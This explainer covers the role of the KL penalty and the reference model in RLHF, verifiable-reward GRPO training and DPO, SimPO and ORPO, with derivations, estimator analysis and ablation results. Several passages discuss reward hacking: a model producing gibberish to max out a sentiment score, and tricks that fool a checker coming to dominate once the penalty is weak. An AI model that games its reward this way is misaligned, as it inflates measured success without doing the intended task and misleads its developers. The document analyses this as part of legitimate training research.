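# Removing the KL penalty or reference model in RLHF and verifiable-reward training: what the ablations show

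## What the reference model does in training, and what it means to remove it

Large language models are first pretrained on a large body of text, then usually trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then trained to give answers that score well on some measure. In that last stage, many recipes keep in memory a frozen copy of the model as it was when the stage began, called the reference model. The training program runs answers through it only to compute how probable they were before the stage began, and uses those probabilities to keep the new model close to the old one.

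Running a separate reference model takes extra memory and computation, and a growing number of training methods do without it. It is hard to establish what these methods lose, if anything, because "removing the reference model" can mean several different changes to the training objective, and other changes are usually made at the same time.

### Policies, rewards and KL divergence

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) write this as π(y|x) in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, where π is the policy, x is the prompt and y is the response.

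The reward is a number that scores a response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a separate network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people would prefer. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program that checks the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the difference with two requests. Scoring an explanation of opportunity cost requires learned judgements of clarity and helpfulness, but if the request is for the sum of all primes below 20, a few lines of code can check for 77 and return a 1. For programming tasks, the checker is often a set of unit tests.

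This difference matters for the reference model because a reward model is an approximation fitted to a limited range of answers, and its scores may mean very little far outside that range. A check for the number 77 does not degrade in the same way, though checkers have their own faults. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture that accompanies the book, Lambert argues that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, and that the penalty is playing a smaller role for that reason.

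To hold one distribution near another, a training program needs a number for the gap between them. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

The sum runs over all possible outcomes y, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives each of them 50%. After some training the policy gives A 90% and B 10%. Then

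KL(policy ‖ reference) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

If the two distributions were identical, the result would be zero. Swapping their order changes the result to 0.511 nats, so KL divergence is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it one.

The order matters more at the extremes. If the policy stops giving B any probability, KL(policy ‖ reference) rises only to 0.693 nats, while KL(reference ‖ policy) is infinite. Penalties in language model training normally put the policy first, so they penalize a policy fairly mildly for dropping some of the reference model's answers, but heavily for adopting answers to which the reference model gave almost no probability. If the reference model gave B only 1% and the policy gave it 50%, the divergence would be 1.61 nats. Real responses have too many possible texts to sum over, so the program estimates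 the divergence from sampled tokens, and the choice of estimator also matters.

### The penalty in RLHF

With these pieces the standard RLHF objective is short. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E{ r(x, y) } − β × KL( π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

Here E means the average over prompts x from the training set and responses y sampled from the policy; r(x, y) is the reward; π_θ is the policy, with adjustable weights θ; π_ref is the reference model; and β (beta) is the penalty per nat. In the two-answer example, suppose A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0. Moving from 50% to 90% on A raises the expected reward by 0.4. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.037, which leaves a net gain of 0.363. At β = 1 the penalty is 0.368, which leaves only 0.032.

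*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of this scheme to pretrained language models, gives several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied and stops the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. In the paper's style-continuation tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because the human judges rated only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. In an example without the penalty, a model rewarded for positive sentiment wrote gibberish such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the sentiment classifier scored as 99.97% positive. An entropy bonus, which rewards variety without using a reference model, did not fix the problem. This was a favourable test for the penalty, because the reward did not depend on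 whether the text made sense, so nothing else in the objective could have kept it readable.

### The reference model inside a preference loss

Not every method samples responses and scores them. A preference loss trains directly on pairs in which someone has marked one response as better. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the RLHF objective above. They started from the known form of its optimal policy, solved for the reward which that policy implies, and put the result into a standard statistical model of pairwise choice. The outcome is a loss to minimise:

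L_DPO = −E{ ln σ( β ln( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β ln( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) }

Here y_w is the preferred ("winning") response and y_l is the rejected ("losing") one. The average runs over the pairs in the dataset, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and every pair contributes ln 2, about 0.693. The loss falls when the policy raises the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference model, by a larger factor than it raises that of the rejected one. β ln(π_θ/π_ref) acts as an implicit reward.

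In DPO, the reference model is part of the score, so there is no separate penalty to switch off. Setting β to zero would fix the loss at 0.693 whatever the policy did, and nothing would train. Removing the reference model therefore requires a different loss.

### Two restraints in GRPO

Much of the RLVR work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question q the program samples a group of G answers, o₁ to o_G, and gives each a reward rᵢ. It then computes an advantage Aᵢ by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is right, that answer gets a positive advantage and the other three get smaller negative ones. The policy then maximises

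E{ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ ( min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ) }

where ρᵢₜ = π_θ(oᵢₜ) / π_old(oᵢₜ)

The index t runs over the |oᵢ| tokens of answer i. The ratio ρᵢₜ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under π_old, the version of the policy that produced this batch of answers. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2.

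Two different older models appear in this formula, π_old and π_ref, and each belongs to a different restraint. Clipping concerns π_old. Take a token in a good answer that had a probability of 1% at sampling time, an example that *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, works through. Once its probability reaches 1.2%, pushing it higher earns no further credit from this batch. But the next batch comes from the updated policy, and the allowance starts again from 1.2%. Twenty batches at the full allowance would carry the token to 38%. Clipping slows the policy down without tying it to any particular place. The KL penalty compares the policy with the same frozen model all the way through, so its charge reflects the total displacement. (Even "frozen" needs a qualification: the iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* replaces the reference model with the current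 policy at the start of each outer round.)

DAPO and the recipes modelled on it remove only the KL penalty. *AgentMath* (2025), for instance, omits it "to facilitate exploration" but keeps clipping, with a raised upper limit. How much restraint remains depends on the number of gradient steps per batch. Clipping can act only after the policy has moved away from the version that produced the batch, and as Lambert points out, many GRPO runs take a single gradient step per batch, so clipping never acts. *DeepSeekMath* itself made one update per batch, with β = 0.04, so only the KL penalty was active. Removing the penalty from that recipe would leave neither restraint, whereas DAPO takes 16 steps per batch, so clipping can still act without the penalty.

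A run labeled "GRPO" no longer necessarily uses a reference model. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) presents the GRPO objective with clipping and no KL term, and mentions the omission in half a sentence. To find out whether a run used a reference model, readers have to check the value of β, the KL coefficient.

### What "removal" can mean

In reinforcement learning, removal means setting β to zero. The rest of the algorithm can stay the same, which makes this the cleanest case to study. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that the objective then depends only on the expected reward, not on the base model. The policy still starts from that model, and the experimenter can still measure its drift, or distance from that starting point, without penalizing it. Lambert shows such a run, with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and β = 0, in which the KL divergence is logged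 over about a million episodes.

In a preference loss, removing the reference model means dropping its log-probabilities from the score, which then depends only on the policy's own log-probabilities. Such a loss is called reference-free. SimPO, the prominent example, also divides each log-probability by the response's length and sets a minimum margin between the two responses' scores. A comparison between SimPO and DPO therefore measures the combined effect of all three changes.

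Other methods replace the reference model with a different anchor, usually a supervised term, −λ ln π_θ(y|x), where λ is a weight. This term rewards the policy for keeping a good response probable in absolute terms. ORPO has such a term, as do SLiC-HF and RRHF, two older losses that Liu and colleagues describe. All three are reference-free in that they never evaluate a reference model, but the supervised term still restrains the policy, so a good result for ORPO is weak evidence that a policy needs no anchor. The two kinds of anchor can also be combined. Lambert's book describes a version of DPO with an added supervised term, and an RLHF objective that both rewards high probability on pretraining text and penalizes KL divergence.

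### Three claims about the term

Disagreement over the reference model mostly concerns three claims, which can be true or false independently of one another.

- The term affects gains: a model trained with it ends up better, or worse, at the target task than one trained without it.
- The term limits reward hacking, meaning that it makes the policy less likely to raise its measured reward without doing what the reward's designers had in mind.
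- The size of either effect depends on the learning rate and the length of the run.

A policy that stays near its starting point cannot learn a completely new way to hack the reward. But *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the KL penalty bounds how much the policy changes and does not control the direction of the change. The penalty guarantees a low probability of hacking only if the reference model already hacks rarely and the bound on the divergence is tight.

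The claim about learning rate and run length matters because a small learning rate and a short run may keep a policy close to the reference model even without a penalty. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found a low KL divergence from the reference model although their loss contains no KL penalty. They attributed this to a small learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of pretrained models. If they are right, an experiment with a low learning rate and a short run could find that the penalty has no effect, and that finding might not hold in a run ten times as long.

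### What a fair ablation needs

An ablation removes one component and keeps the rest fixed. For this term, fixing the rest takes some thought.

Both arms of the ablation should start from the same model and use the same data, which for a preference loss means the same preference pairs. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training examples, so the two arms train on different answers once their policies diverge. An experimenter can hold constant only the prompts, the checker or reward model, and the number of samples.

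Each arm also needs its own tuning. A learning rate chosen with the penalty in place may be too high without it, and a reader could then wrongly attribute the poor result to removing the penalty. *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) trains a model to spot faked faces. On one dataset from outside the training domain, its best configuration, at β = 0.1, had an error score of 0.409. Doubling the learning rate raised the error to 0.423, while raising β to 0.2 gave 0.428 and lowering it to 0.04 gave 0.432. Because the two settings shift the result by similar amounts, comparing two values of β at one arbitrary learning rate could easily mislead. Meng and colleagues likewise found tuning crucial for every offline preference method they tried, including DPO.

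Ablations of the KL penalty need several random seeds because single runs are noisy and because β alone doesn't determine how far the policy drifts from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments they therefore used a controller that raised β when the divergence was above a target and lowered it when it was below. Comparing runs at equal β can give a different result from comparing them at equal divergence.

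The result should also rest on a measure other than the training reward. The model trained without the penalty optimises only that reward, so it would probably score higher whether or not it improved; the gibberish at 99.97% is the extreme case. One outside measure may not be enough. In the face-spoofing experiments, β = 0.2 did worse than β = 0.1 on the unfamiliar dataset just mentioned but better on the familiar one, with an error of 0.030 against 0.035.

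Even an ablation that meets all these conditions measures the term's effect only within one recipe. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) varied a training recipe for small models in twelve ways, with 70 runs per setting. One change added a KL penalty with β = 1, far above the usual range. Another divided the advantage by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does. Making both changes gave about the same result as making neither, so the penalty's effect depended on how the recipe scaled its advantages.

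## What the mathematics predicts when the penalty is removed

The RLHF objective with a KL penalty has exactly one best policy, given by a short formula, but there is usually no single best policy once the penalty is removed (β = 0). Comparing the two cases shows what removal should change in a run long enough to reach the optimum. Real runs stop before that point, and many apply a different penalty from the one in their papers' formulas, so the gradients matter as much as the optimum.

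### The best policy under the penalty

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. Take the reference model, multiply the probability of each response by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) × exp( r(y)/β )

To see that this is the optimum, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln π*(y) − β ln π_ref(y) + β ln Z. Putting that into the objective makes the reference terms cancel:

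E{ r(y) } − β KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref ) = β ln Z − β KL( π_θ ‖ π* )

The policy has no influence on β ln Z. The remaining divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy equals π*. Lambert, who gives the same derivation, calls π* the reward-tilted reference. (DPO starts from the same formula, in which the reference ends up as a fixed margin for each preference pair.)

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the reference model is right 1% of the time. The tilt multiplies the probability of every right answer by exp(1/β) and the probability of every wrong answer by 1, then rescales them all to sum to 1. The success rate at the optimum is therefore 0.01 × exp(1/β) / (0.01 × exp(1/β) + 0.99).

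| β | exp(1/β) | Success at the optimum | KL from the reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 2.09 |
| 0.04 | 72 billion | nearly 100% | 4.61 |

At β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the optimal policy fails about once in 700 million attempts. Even if the reference model solved the problem only once in a million attempts, the optimal policy would succeed more than 99.99% of the time. This is because the total penalty is bounded. To be right every time, the policy needs to move only ln(1/0.01) = 4.61 nats from a reference model that succeeds 1% of the time, which adds a penalty of 0.18 at this β and raises the expected reward by 0.99.

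GRPO weakens the penalty further by dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation. For a reward of 0 or 1, that standard deviation is typically at most about 0.5, and at a 1% success rate it is about 0.1. Dividing the reward term by 0.1 has the same effect on the balance between reward and penalty as multiplying β by 0.1, so a nominal β of 0.04 acts like 0.004.

### What a small β still decides

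A penalty this weak hardly limits how often the optimal policy succeeds, but it determines which right answers the policy gives. All right answers earn the same reward, so the tilt multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and keeps them in the same proportions as in the reference model. If a problem has only two correct solutions, and the reference model gives one 0.9% of the time and the other 0.1%, the optimal policy at β = 0.04 gives them 90% and 10% of the time.

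At β = 0 every split between the two solutions scores the same, including 100% for either one. Shrinking β towards zero is therefore different from setting it to zero. As β shrinks, the optimum approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed. At β = 0 that policy is only one of infinitely many optima, and the outcome depends on the starting weights, the samples and the optimiser. (Sampling from the policy itself also tends to limit drift.)

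Removing the penalty should therefore affect the variety of correct answers before it affects accuracy. But the penalty favors variety only slightly. In the example, a policy that gives only the more common solution is 0.105 nats further from the reference than π* is. At β = 0.04, this lowers the penalized reward by 0.004, a difference that sampling noise could easily hide. Giving only the rarer solution lowers it by 0.092.

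The same arithmetic applies to reward hacking. Suppose the reference model finds an honest solution 1% of the time and a trick that fools the checker 0.01% of the time. If both get a reward of 1, the trick makes up about 1% of the optimal policy's answers at any small β, but could make up any share at β = 0. If the trick gets 1.2, its odds relative to the honest solution rise by a factor of exp(0.2/0.04) = 148 at β = 0.04, and it makes up about 60% of the answers. The penalty protects fairly well against a hack that gets the same reward as an honest solution, but little against one that gets noticeably more. Heavy-tailed errors in the reward model make this problem worse.

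### The penalty has no force at the start

The optimum describes where training would end. On the way there the weights follow the gradient, and for the penalty the gradient is

∇KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref ) = E{ ln( π_θ(y)/π_ref(y) ) × ∇ln π_θ(y) }

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights, the average is over responses sampled from the policy, and ∇ln π_θ(y) is the direction that makes response y more probable. The product rule also produces a term E{ ∇ln π_θ(y) }, which is always zero because it equals the gradient of the sum of all response probabilities, and that sum is always 1.

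When the policy equals the reference model, the logarithm is zero for every response, so the penalty's gradient is zero. Runs usually start with the two equal, so a correctly implemented penalty has no effect on the first update, whatever the value of β.

The penalty's force then grows as the policy drifts from the reference model. In the earlier example, the reference model gives answers A and B a probability of 50% each, A earns a reward of 1, and β = 0.1. The reward pushes the probability of A up with a constant strength of 1. The penalty pushes back with a strength of 0.004 when that probability is 51%, 0.04 at 60%, and 0.22 at 90%.

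In a short run, or one with a low learning rate, the policy may stay so close to the reference model that the penalty is negligible. Ablations that find no effect from removing the penalty are therefore hard to interpret unless they also report how far the policy drifted.

### Three estimators and two places to put them

Training code has to estimate the divergence from samples. With u = π_ref(y)/π_θ(y), the three common estimators, which go back to a note by the researcher John Schulman, are

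k1 = −ln u

k2 = ½ (ln u)²

k3 = u − 1 − ln u

Suppose the policy has moved to 90% A and 10% B, where the true divergence is 0.368 nats. A sampled A gives k1 = 0.588 and a sampled B gives k1 = −1.609, and their weighted average is 0.368. The k3 values are 0.143 and 2.391, which also average to 0.368, and k3 is never negative. The k2 values average to 0.285, so k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence's value.

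Many practitioners prefer k3 to k1 because it usually varies less from sample to sample, but that advantage disappears when the policy has become much narrower than the reference. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two bell curves whose true divergence is 1.13 nats. Over four repeats of 10,000 samples each, k1's standard deviation stayed near 0.7, while k3's ranged from 1.5 to 26.7.

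But a penalty works through its gradient, and an accurate measurement can have a useless gradient. The policy's weights affect the average of k in two ways, since they change the value of k for a given response and they change which responses come up:

∇E{ k } = E{ ∇k } + E{ k × ∇ln π_θ(y) }

Code that adds k to the loss and differentiates through it computes only the first term. Code that subtracts βk from the reward treats k as a fixed number, so it computes only the second. The effect of omitting a term depends on the estimator.

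- **k1 as a loss.** The derivative of k1 is ∇ln π_θ(y), which averages to zero. The reference model has dropped out completely, and only noise remains.
- **k1 in the reward.** The second term is exactly the gradient of KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) given above. Because the first term averages to zero for k1, nothing is missing.
- **k2 as a loss.** Differentiating the square gives ln(π_θ/π_ref) × ∇ln π_θ(y), which is again the correct gradient. The worst of the three as a measurement is the only one that works as a loss.
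- **k3 as a loss.** The derivative is (1 − u) × ∇ln π_θ(y). On average this is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), with the two distributions swapped.
- **k3 in the reward.** The result is the gradient of KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) minus that of KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ).

Most of this literature calls KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) the reverse KL and KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) the forward KL, but *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses "reverse" for KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ).

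The table below shows the size of the error when A has probability 90% and B has 10%. Its last column shows how strongly each version pushes the probability of A back down, before multiplying by β.

| Version | What its average gradient minimises | Push back towards the reference |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | KL(policy ‖ reference) | 2.20 |
| k2 as a loss | KL(policy ‖ reference) | 2.20 |
| k3 as a loss | KL(reference ‖ policy) | 4.44 |
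| k1 as a loss | nothing | 0 |
| k3 in the reward | the first divergence minus the second | −2.25 |

The negative number means that putting k3 in the reward drives the policy further from the reference. The penalty is 0.143 for answer A and 2.391 for answer B. The policy already gives B too rarely, and the larger penalty makes it give B even less often. With k1 in the reward, B receives a bonus of 1.609, so the policy gives it more often again.

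To know what an ablation removed, a reader needs to know which KL estimator was used and whether it was in the reward or the loss, as well as β. If the penalised arm used k1 as a loss, removing "the KL penalty" removed only some noise, so nothing else could make the results differ. If it used k3 in the reward, removal would look like a great improvement whether or not staying near a reference model is useful. If it used k3 as a loss, as GRPO does, the experiment tested a forward-KL penalty, whatever its stated objective. Tang and Munos found losses with such faults in two open-source training libraries, TRL and Open Instruct, and in the published pseudocode for GRPO.

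### How different the forward-KL penalty is

Swapping the order of the two distributions changes the optimum. Tang and Munos give the best policy under the forward-KL penalty as

π(y) = β × π_ref(y) / ( λ − r(y) )

where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. For the problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time, this formula gives the following success rates.

| β | Optimum with KL(policy ‖ reference) | Optimum with KL(reference ‖ policy) |
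|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.04 | nearly 100% | 96% |

The forward penalty is looser than the reverse penalty at large β and stricter at small β. It becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any of the reference model's answers, including the wrong ones, so wrong answers keep about 4% of their original probability at β = 0.04. Like the reverse penalty, it preserves the reference model's proportions among right answers.

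The starting success rate also affects which of the two penalties is stricter. If the reference model already succeeds half the time, the forward penalty is stricter at every β. Two runs with the same β but different estimators are therefore constrained to different degrees, and a difference in their scores may come from the strength of the constraint rather than the correctness of the gradient.

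Near the reference model, though, the two divergences are almost equal, so k3 as a loss should behave much like the correct gradient. Tang and Munos tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the 7,500 competition problems in the MATH training set. At β = 0.001, k3 as a loss and the correct gradient gave similar curves of reward against divergence. With k1 as a loss, the policy drifted furthest for a given reward, whatever the value of β.

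To see what happens far from the reference, they dropped the reward and trained the 8-billion-parameter model solely to match a 70-billion-parameter one. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL divergence from the small model to the large one, while k3 as a loss made little progress. They suspect the choice would also matter in long reinforcement learning runs that drift far from the starting point, but did not test this.

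### What happened when researchers compared the versions

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of a penalty that does nothing. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on 7,300 mathematics prompts, making one update per batch so that the samples always came from the current policy. All penalised runs used β = 0.5. The table gives average percentage scores on a group of mathematics benchmarks and on three general ones (ARC-c, GPQA and MMLU-Pro).

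| | 7B, maths | 7B, general | 1.5B, maths | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 as a loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 as a loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 as a loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

On mathematics, k1 as a loss is indistinguishable from no penalty. Someone who ablated only that version would have concluded that the KL penalty makes no difference, but the two versions that do restrain the policy lowered the 7B model's score by 10 to 12 points. The noise from k1 may have had some effect, because late in the 7B run the policy trained with it drifted further from the reference than the policy trained with no penalty.

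These scores are poor evidence about penalties of normal strength. A β of 0.5 is more than ten times the value in *DeepSeekMath*, and in the 1% example it would limit the optimal success rate to 7%. The large gaps on the general benchmarks may not reflect knowledge or reasoning either. Before training, the 7B model scored 18.2% on ARC-c, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing would give about 25%. Much of the later gain may come from learning to answer in a form the grader accepts, and a strong penalty would slow that learning too.

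The two working versions differed as the formulas suggest they would for a large β. At both sizes, k2 held the policy closer to the reference, while k3 allowed more drift and scored slightly higher. The paper recommends k2 because its gradient is correct and its training curves are steadier, but its results show that a correctly implemented penalty can still hurt performance.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared k1 and k3, each in the reward and as a loss, at normal values of β (0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1). It trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH and averaged final scores over three seeds. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β, which fits the negative push in the table of gradients. With k1 as a loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at some values, but its stable runs matched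 the run without a penalty.

Of the two usable versions left, k1 in the reward beat k3 as a loss on all the evaluation tasks. At β = 0.05, the average relative improvement for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. This reversal makes it hard to argue that a correct gradient specifically helps a model generalise.

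Shah and colleagues attribute the advantage to the correct gradient. In a shorter supporting experiment, they put the estimator in both places, which restores the full gradient formula. Both k1 and k3 then did better than k3 as a loss alone. But all these experiments compare versions at equal β, not at equal divergence. Performance fell as β rose in both usable versions, so the version that restrained the policy less would be expected to score higher.

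One of their measurements does confirm the mathematical prediction that k3 as a loss penalises the forward KL. During training, KL(reference ‖ policy) stayed lower with k3 as a loss than with k1 in the reward.

None of this shows that the correct penalty is better than no penalty. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on CodeIO, where the model predicts a program's outputs from its inputs or the reverse, the run with no penalty did better than all the runs with β = 0.1.

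The ranking of estimators roughly carries over to diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text over several passes instead of writing one token after another. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) applies the three estimators as losses. Training became unstable with k1 as its estimated divergence fell sharply below zero. It was also unstable with k3, but stayed smooth with k2.

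### Long responses and stale samples

The derivations so far assume that a response is a single choice and that the current policy produced it, but training code usually breaks both assumptions.

Most code computes the penalty token by token. An early token affects which tokens come later, and so how large their penalties are, but a token-level loss leaves out this effect. Even k2 as a loss then gives only part of the gradient for the whole response. Liu and colleagues prove that k2 as a loss is equivalent to k1 in the reward for single choices, but the equivalence is not exact when the loss is computed token by token. In the 70B-to-8B experiment, Tang and Munos found that crediting each token with the later penalties reduced the divergence faster than the best token-level loss.

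The other assumption fails whenever a recipe takes several gradient steps per batch, because after the first step the samples come from an older policy, π_old. The average gradient of k1 as a loss is then no longer zero. Minimising the average of ln π_θ(y) over old samples makes those samples less probable, which pushes the policy away from π_old. Shah and colleagues saw worse instability when k1 was used as a loss on stale samples.

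The standard remedy is to weight each sample by w = π_θ(y)/π_old(y), which corrects for how much more or less likely the current policy is to produce it than the old policy was. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, note that GRPO applies this weight to the reward term but not the KL term. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model, describes a version of GRPO that also weights the KL term, so the penalty becomes w × k3.

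The change does more than correct for staleness. Differentiating w × k3 produces one term from w and one from k3:

∇( w × k3 ) = w × ( k3 + 1 − u ) × ∇ln π_θ(y) = w × ln( π_θ(y)/π_ref(y) ) × ∇ln π_θ(y)

The u terms cancel, leaving the reverse-KL gradient for that choice. This holds even when the samples are fresh and w equals 1, because w still has a derivative, which supplies the half of the formula that is missing when k3 is used as a loss. GRPO runs with the corrected and original terms therefore penalise different divergences, even at the same β and with one update per batch.

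*DeepSeek-V3.2* justifies the correction on practical grounds. The original k3 gradient puts an enormous weight on any sampled token that the policy has made much rarer than it was in the reference model. If the reference model gave the token 50% and the policy gives it 1%, the weight is 49, against 3.9 for the correct gradient. Most batches will contain no such token, but the occasional batch that does will produce a very large update. The paper credits the correction with more stable convergence but reports no ablation of it. It also finds that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that in mathematics a weak penalty, or none, can improve performance.

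*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a different fix, called k3+, which has the value of k3 and the gradient of k2. This gradient is correct on fresh samples and biased on stale ones, though generally less biased than the gradients of k1 and k3.

The corrected objectives score well on benchmarks, but these results cannot isolate the effect of the correction. Zhang and colleagues derived correctly weighted losses for both directions of KL, called Regularized Policy Gradient (RPG), and trained with them on the DAPO mathematics dataset. After 400 steps with responses of up to 8,000 tokens, one reverse-KL variant scored 57.1% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students, and 50.7% on the 2025 edition. DAPO, which has no KL penalty, scored 54.4% and 44.7%, and GRPO scored 37.5% and 33.5%.

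RPG also changes how clipping works, and the GRPO baseline used a tighter clipping range than the other methods. More importantly, RPG periodically replaces its reference model with the current policy, so its penalty limits how fast the policy moves between replacements but does not tie it to the initial model. RPG's lead over DAPO is therefore not evidence for keeping a frozen reference.

The clearest benefit of a penalty in these papers comes from very stale samples. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, in an asynchronous setup, where some machines keep generating answers with older copies of the policy while others update it. They tested three levels of asynchrony with β = 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty, but k1 in the reward and k3 as a loss both kept it stable, even though neither has a correct gradient under these conditions.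 The pattern was the same for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH. They also cite earlier work showing that regularly resetting the reference model can close the performance gap between training with and without the penalty.

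## The original SimPO and ORPO experiments

The two best-known preference losses without a reference model date from 2024. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) merged preference training into supervised fine-tuning. *SimPO* (Meng et al., 2024), published two months later, keeps DPO's separate training stage but changes its loss. Both papers used models with at most 9 billion parameters, and their comparisons between losses still matter even though newer models overtook their benchmark scores long ago.

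### DPO's reference is a margin for each pair

In DPO, the reference model enters the loss only through two log-probabilities per pair. Collecting them in one place gives

L_DPO = −E{ ln σ( β ln π_θ(y_w|x) − β ln π_θ(y_l|x) − γ_ref ) }

γ_ref = β ln π_ref(y_w|x) − β ln π_ref(y_l|x)

Because the reference model is frozen, γ_ref is a fixed number for each pair. Meng and colleagues call it an implicit target margin, and *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) writes the same quantity, with the sign reversed, as a constant offset. The reference model affects DPO only through these numbers. Its role is narrower than in reinforcement learning, where the penalty applies to whatever text the policy currently generates, because DPO compares the policy with the reference only on responses already in the dataset.

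DPO rewards a policy for improving on the reference model's ranking, whether or not the final ranking is right. Suppose β = 0.1, and the reference model gives the winning response a log-probability of −110 and the losing one −100, perhaps because the winner is longer. Then γ_ref is −1. The policy starts out equal to the reference model, so the pair's initial loss is 0.693. If training narrows the gap from 10 nats to 5, the loss falls to 0.474, even though the policy still makes the losing response 148 times as likely as the winning one.

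Deleting γ_ref changes which pairs dominate training. The pair above would start with a loss of 1.313, while a pair whose winner is 10 nats ahead would start at 0.313. DPO initially gives both pairs equal weight in the gradient. Without γ_ref, the pair with the less probable winner gets 2.7 times as much weight. Long responses have lower log-probabilities, so the less probable winner is often the longer response, and the policy learns to favour long text.

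Real preference data contain many such pairs. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, checked a supervised fine-tuned Mistral model on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Before preference training, the model gave the winning response the higher probability in only 43.5% of the pairs. γ_ref is therefore a poor guide to quality, as *AlphaDPO* (2024) also argues, but it does correct for length.

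A training program can compute every γ_ref in advance and then unload the reference model, which weakens the practical case for removing the model from the objective. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO cut run time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. They acknowledge in a footnote that DPO could use as little memory as SimPO if the reference model were run separately.

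### SimPO's three changes

SimPO drops γ_ref, divides each log-probability by the response's length |y| in tokens, and subtracts a fixed margin γ that is the same for every pair:

L_SimPO = −E{ ln σ( (β/|y_w|) ln π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) ln π_θ(y_l|x) − γ ) }

β has a different scale here. The experiments used values of 2.0 and 2.5, against 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO, but for a 200-token response a β of 2 multiplies the total log-probability by only 0.01. The margin is easiest to read per token. With β = 2.0 and γ = 1.6, the values for one of the Mistral models, the loss on a pair reaches 0.693 only when the winner's average log-probability per token is 0.8 nats above the loser's. The winner's tokens are then about 2.2 times as probable, on a geometric average.

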